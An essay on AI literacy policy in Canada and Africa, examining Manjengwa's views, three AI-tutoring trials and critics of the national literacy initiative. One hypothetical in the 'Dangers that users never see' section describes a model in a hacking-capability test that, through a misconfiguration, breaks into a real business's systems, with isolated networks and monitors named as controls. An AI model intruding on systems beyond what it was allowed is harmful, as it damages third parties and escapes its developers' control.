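Overall trust is also a poor measure of judgement. Before a course, a student might accept 90% of a chatbot's correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Afterwards, she might accept 85% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, her overall acceptance has fallen from 85% to about 63%, and a survey would show a loss of trust even though she has become much better at telling good answers from bad. A fair test of literacy teaching would measure the gap between students' acceptance of correct and wrong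 answers before and after the course, preferably with a comparison group that didn't take it.

Someone who reads about the worm in Manjengwa's op-ed may come away more worried, with good reason. If some of the dangers are real, a course that makes everyone calmer has failed.

The last claim is that informed people can help set the rules. Wong and Kindarji, in *Digital literacy will be key in a world transformed by AI*, point out that democracies rely on citizens' knowledge and participation. Manjengwa ends her op-ed by asking readers, as "homework", to discuss the AI strategy at the dinner table, with a neighbour or in line for coffee.

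There is a little evidence that informed discussion can shift opinion. In the WONK episode of 15 October 2026, a guest described a project in which the share of participants who said Canadian democracy was okay rose from 64% to 78% after they received good information and talked to one another, according to Pod Engine. The subject wasn't AI, and some of the rise may have come from participants enjoying being listened to.

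People also need a way to participate, such as a consultation or a vote, and teaching that prepares them for it. Policy Options (2026), commenting on Canada's national AI literacy initiative, argues that school programmes must prioritise a critical understanding of AI's risks over enthusiastic adoption. Learning only to write better prompts does not prepare someone to judge a bill on AI safety.

### Dangers that users never see

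Even a well-taught public can do little directly about dangers that arise inside AI companies. Suppose a company tests how well its new model can break into computers. It tells the model that the targets are simulated, but a configuration mistake has connected the test to the internet. The model continues its task and breaks into a real business's systems.

Users could not prevent this by checking a chatbot's answers more carefully, and the business whose systems it entered may never have used the model. A properly isolated test network or a monitor able to stop the model would help, and the AI company controls both.

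A natural reply is that companies are more likely to take such precautions if governments require them, and that voters and officials need to understand AI to bring in those requirements. Manjengwa comes close to saying this. In the op-ed she describes public understanding of AI's opportunities and risks as "critical for democratic participation and digital resilience", and she separately calls for regulation and serious money for safety research, but she doesn't say that the public needs literacy to demand those safeguards.

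The reply is stronger for officials than for voters. Nearly eight in ten Canadians in the Social Media Lab survey already supported regulating generative AI, though most of them did not feel they knew the rules, so the public demand already exists. Someone still has to turn it into requirements, such as an independent check that a test network is cut off from the internet, or a deadline for telling the owner of a system that a model has entered it. Manjengwa proposes training public servants in productivity, which would not teach them to write such rules.

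## What she asks of teachers, schools and governments

Manjengwa set out what she wants from schools and governments at the WISE 11 education summit in late 2023, when she was at ChainML. By then, researchers had studied tutoring software for decades but had published little on tutors built on the technology behind ChatGPT. They published more evidence on these tutors in 2026.

### AI in African education

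When Edugist asked her to compare Africa with Canada, she said "Let's avoid generalisations", because people in Africa were already doing pioneering work in AI. She then divided education into administration, teaching, learning and research, and gave an example of how AI could help with each in Africa.

Her example for administration was college admission, which can still require applicants to send in physical papers. An online form would solve much of that problem without AI. AI could help with harder tasks, such as reading thousands of scanned certificates. If a college also used software to rank applicants, it would face the same risks of bias as an employer using a hiring tool.

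She described pupils who study titration, a way of measuring how much of a substance is in a solution, and have to learn the colour of potassium permanganate from a textbook. In a common school experiment, the pupil drips this deep purple solution into one containing iron. The colour keeps vanishing until all the iron has reacted, and then a faint pink remains. This is hard to picture from a page. A video would show it cheaply, but an AI tutor would be more useful when the pupil wants to know why the pink disappeared the first few times.

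Manjengwa said students must have access to AI because people use it at work. She uses chatbots, code generators and image generators in her job. She also said Africans rely on studies from elsewhere and on outsiders' help with the diseases they suffer from, although "we are capable, we are intelligent". AI can make it cheaper for a small team to search the literature or analyse patient records, but someone still has to pay to collect the records, and that may be the bigger obstacle.

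The interviewer also suggested that the engineers who write educational software often don't work with educators. Manjengwa called this a good point but said there was "room for everyone". She had learned on the job herself and sympathised with people at work who have no time for pedagogy. Her sympathy is understandable, but it doesn't help pupils who get badly designed lessons, and engineers who have no time to study teaching can still work with teachers.

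She advised governments to start with leadership and political will. Leaders should agree on a priority, such as creating jobs or resolving conflict, and then ask companies how they can help. The order matters because companies tend to offer what they already sell. A ministry that begins by meeting a tutoring company may well buy tutors when its schools most need electricity. Kume Luvhani, who runs the organisation Vaxowave, made a related argument at a Johannesburg roundtable in August 2026. According to tech.africa's *AI will amplify African education’s gaps, not close them*, she said that AI will magnify whatever system it enters, and that the main constraint is whether schools can deliver what they are supposed to teach.

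### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested whether AI can improve teaching. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google & Fab AI, 2026) reports on a trial in government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers remedial mathematics in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) covers an assistant at the University of Maryland. All three give results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the class past about one in ten classmates.

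| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Middle school pupils behind in mathematics | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| How students met the tutor | In pairs, in half of their mathematics lessons | One click away during daily practice | Optional, on the course website |
| Use | 69% reached the planned 12 hours | The median student messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
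| Result | Mathematics scores up 0.26 SD | Mathematics scores up 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | Final grades down 0.37 SD in sections of the same course |

The Sierra Leone trial had the best result and gave teachers the largest role. They set the objectives, wrote the first prompts and led a class discussion after pupils had worked in pairs with Google's Gemini, one typing and the other taking notes. Each school also had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems. The trial tested all of this together, so it can't show how much of the gain was due to Gemini. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used it. The estimate of the gain is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

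Stronger pupils gained most. The expected gain was about 0.26 standard deviations (SD) for a pupil who started at the average, and it rose by about 0.195 SD for each SD above that. A pupil who started one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD, and one who started one SD below would gain about 0.06 SD. The class as a whole improved, but the gap between stronger and weaker pupils widened. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading and digital skills held weaker pupils back.

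In Tennessee, pupils who were behind had to seek out the AI tutor themselves. The tutor, Khanmigo, is part of the practice site Khan Academy and asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Nearly every pupil tried it, but in the second year the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way". The gains were about what Oreopoulos and Low would expect from Khan Academy without the AI. They may still be good value at roughly $15 per student a year, but most of them probably came from the practice.

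A pupil who is lost in fractions may not know what to ask. This gives some support to Manjengwa's view that students need experience with these tools, although access alone gave the Tennessee pupils plenty of opportunity to gain it. Teaching pupils how to ask for help might work better than access alone, but the trial did not compare pupils with and without such lessons.

The Maryland result is hard to explain as an effect of tutoring, though it looks alarming, especially because the estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, pointed out that few students had used the assistant, and that only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer. Across all courses, including those matched only with similar ones, grades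 fell by 0.29 SD. If the 15% who used the assistant accounted for the whole fall, their grades would have dropped by an average of 1.9 SD (0.29 ÷ 0.15), enough to move an average student to the bottom 3%.

That is implausible for a tool that about 40% of its users opened only once. Instructors may have taught differently when the assistant was available, or the 15 who had it may have happened to mark more harshly than the 15 who didn't. Students with the assistant also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments, which warrants further investigation. The trial is equally weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning and that it harms first-generation students most.

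Other research from 2026 also suggests that design matters. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), some instructors built practice tutors that withheld final answers, or a coding partner that explained errors without writing the graded code. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a mathematics tutor available to 6,000 pupils in Arizona. It could talk with them in Spanish and six other languages, and it appeared to reach some English learners and pupils with disabilities. Pupils who used it regularly scored higher, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

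The lesson for Manjengwa's case is that giving everyone the same tool does not include everyone equally. A school that wants AI to help pupils who are behind should check their results separately, since a good average can hide their lack of progress. None of the three main trials measured her other aim, preparing students for work. Algebra scores don't show whether pupils have learned to use a chatbot well or to question its answers.

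### Her work at Mila

Manjengwa is senior director of education and development in Mila's talent and ecosystem team. According to her WISE biography, she has designed and delivered programmes there on the responsible adoption of AI, and has led AI education for students, professionals and policymakers, though not necessarily at Mila. According to her FWD50 biography, she works with governments and organisations on AI policy and responsible adoption.

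Neither biography names a Mila programme, so they do not show which courses she wrote or teaches. Her role in them cannot be assumed, because at Vector she spoke for a bias course that Sayyed Nezhadi taught. WISE also says she has advised the federal government on AI policy and productivity, but does not connect that advice with the national strategy.

### Canada's AI literacy plan

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched that strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. The government wants to raise AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034, according to the launch statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). The government also promised a National AI Literacy Initiative with entry-level training for everyone, and access to "trusted AI agents" for every post-secondary student.

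The strategy calls better training and literacy "the foundation on which everything else depends", according to CFJC Today. Carney said the training would help Canadians understand AI, use it safely and confidently, and put it to work in their own lives. A few weeks earlier, *Canada's AI Strategy Must Address the Technology's Use in K-12 Education* (Côté and Naylor, 2026) had given a more demanding account of literacy, which included knowing how AI works at a basic level, checking its outputs for accuracy and bias, and understanding its effects on society. Carney's "safely" could cover all of this, but people can use a chatbot confidently for years without checking its answers.

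The government launched the initiative on 9 September with Amii, Mila's counterpart in Alberta (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative*, 2026). *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy* (Friesen, 2026) reports targets of up to one million post-secondary students and more than 50,000 school educators. If the courses reach all of them, the $13 million comes to about $12 per person, not counting anyone else who takes part. The strategy also puts $30 million into CanCode, which funds non-profit groups that teach digital skills to young people and instructors. According to the Cultural Policy Hub, the government expects libraries and community organisations to help train adults, but the strategy earmarks no money for that.

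The student course takes three hours and is free at universities that join (Sheahan, 2026, *University students are first in line for Canada’s new free AI literacy program*). The version for all Canadians takes 90 minutes and was due to go live in December (Nichols, 2026, *Minister says Canada’s national AI literacy training will go live next month*). It is half the length of Manjengwa's privacy course, which is enough time to show people that a fluent answer can be false but leaves little time to practise spotting false answers.

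The goal of 60% adoption fits poorly with Manjengwa's advice to governments. It measures how widely a tool is used, whereas she wanted leaders to choose a problem and then ask what would help. The strategy's health programme is closer to her advice because it starts with diagnosis and patient care. A literacy course built around adoption may also teach little about when not to use AI.

### Critics who want safeguards in schools first

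The Canadian Teachers' Federation (2026) said the initiative puts adoption before safety. In Policy Options, Mia Travers-Hayward, a policy analyst at the federation, rejected the government's reasoning that literacy builds trust, which leads to adoption. She argued that people distrust AI because they lack protection from its harms, and noted that the strategy offered learning kits to only 3,000 of the country's 420,000 public educators. The September target of 50,000 would reach about one in eight.

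Her main worry is cognitive offloading, in which students hand their thinking to a chatbot. One English teacher described pupils asking ChatGPT what their own favourite memory was. Travers-Hayward wants regulators to cover AI tutors that imitate people, national standards for the software that schools buy, and a slower rollout while research catches up. Côté and Naylor are more open to AI in class. They would use it to remove some obstacles, such as trouble finding research material, but keep the effort that builds skill, such as analysing that material.

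Manjengwa agrees with much of what these critics say. She wants young people to know that AI makes mistakes and isn't their friend, and she supports regulation and more money for safety research. They differ most clearly on timing. At WISE she said African students "must have access to tools and techniques", and she did not ask for safeguards in schools first. She was talking about preparing students for work, so her remark doesn't directly address Canadian teachers' worries about younger children. But Fireside's workshops accept children from age ten, which suggests she is comfortable with an early start.

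Schools could meet much of both demands by separating lessons about AI from lessons taught with it. A teacher can put a chatbot's wrong answer on the board and ask the class to find the mistake, and no pupil needs an account. Pupils would learn to question AI now, while schools waited for better evidence on AI tutors.

University students are older than school pupils, and many already use AI. Barshay reports that Maryland's provost asked Liu to study the assistant before the university offered it to all 40,000 students. Canada could also study the agents it has promised by introducing them first at randomly chosen colleges and comparing students' unaided work there with that of students at other colleges. It should report the results separately for students who started behind.
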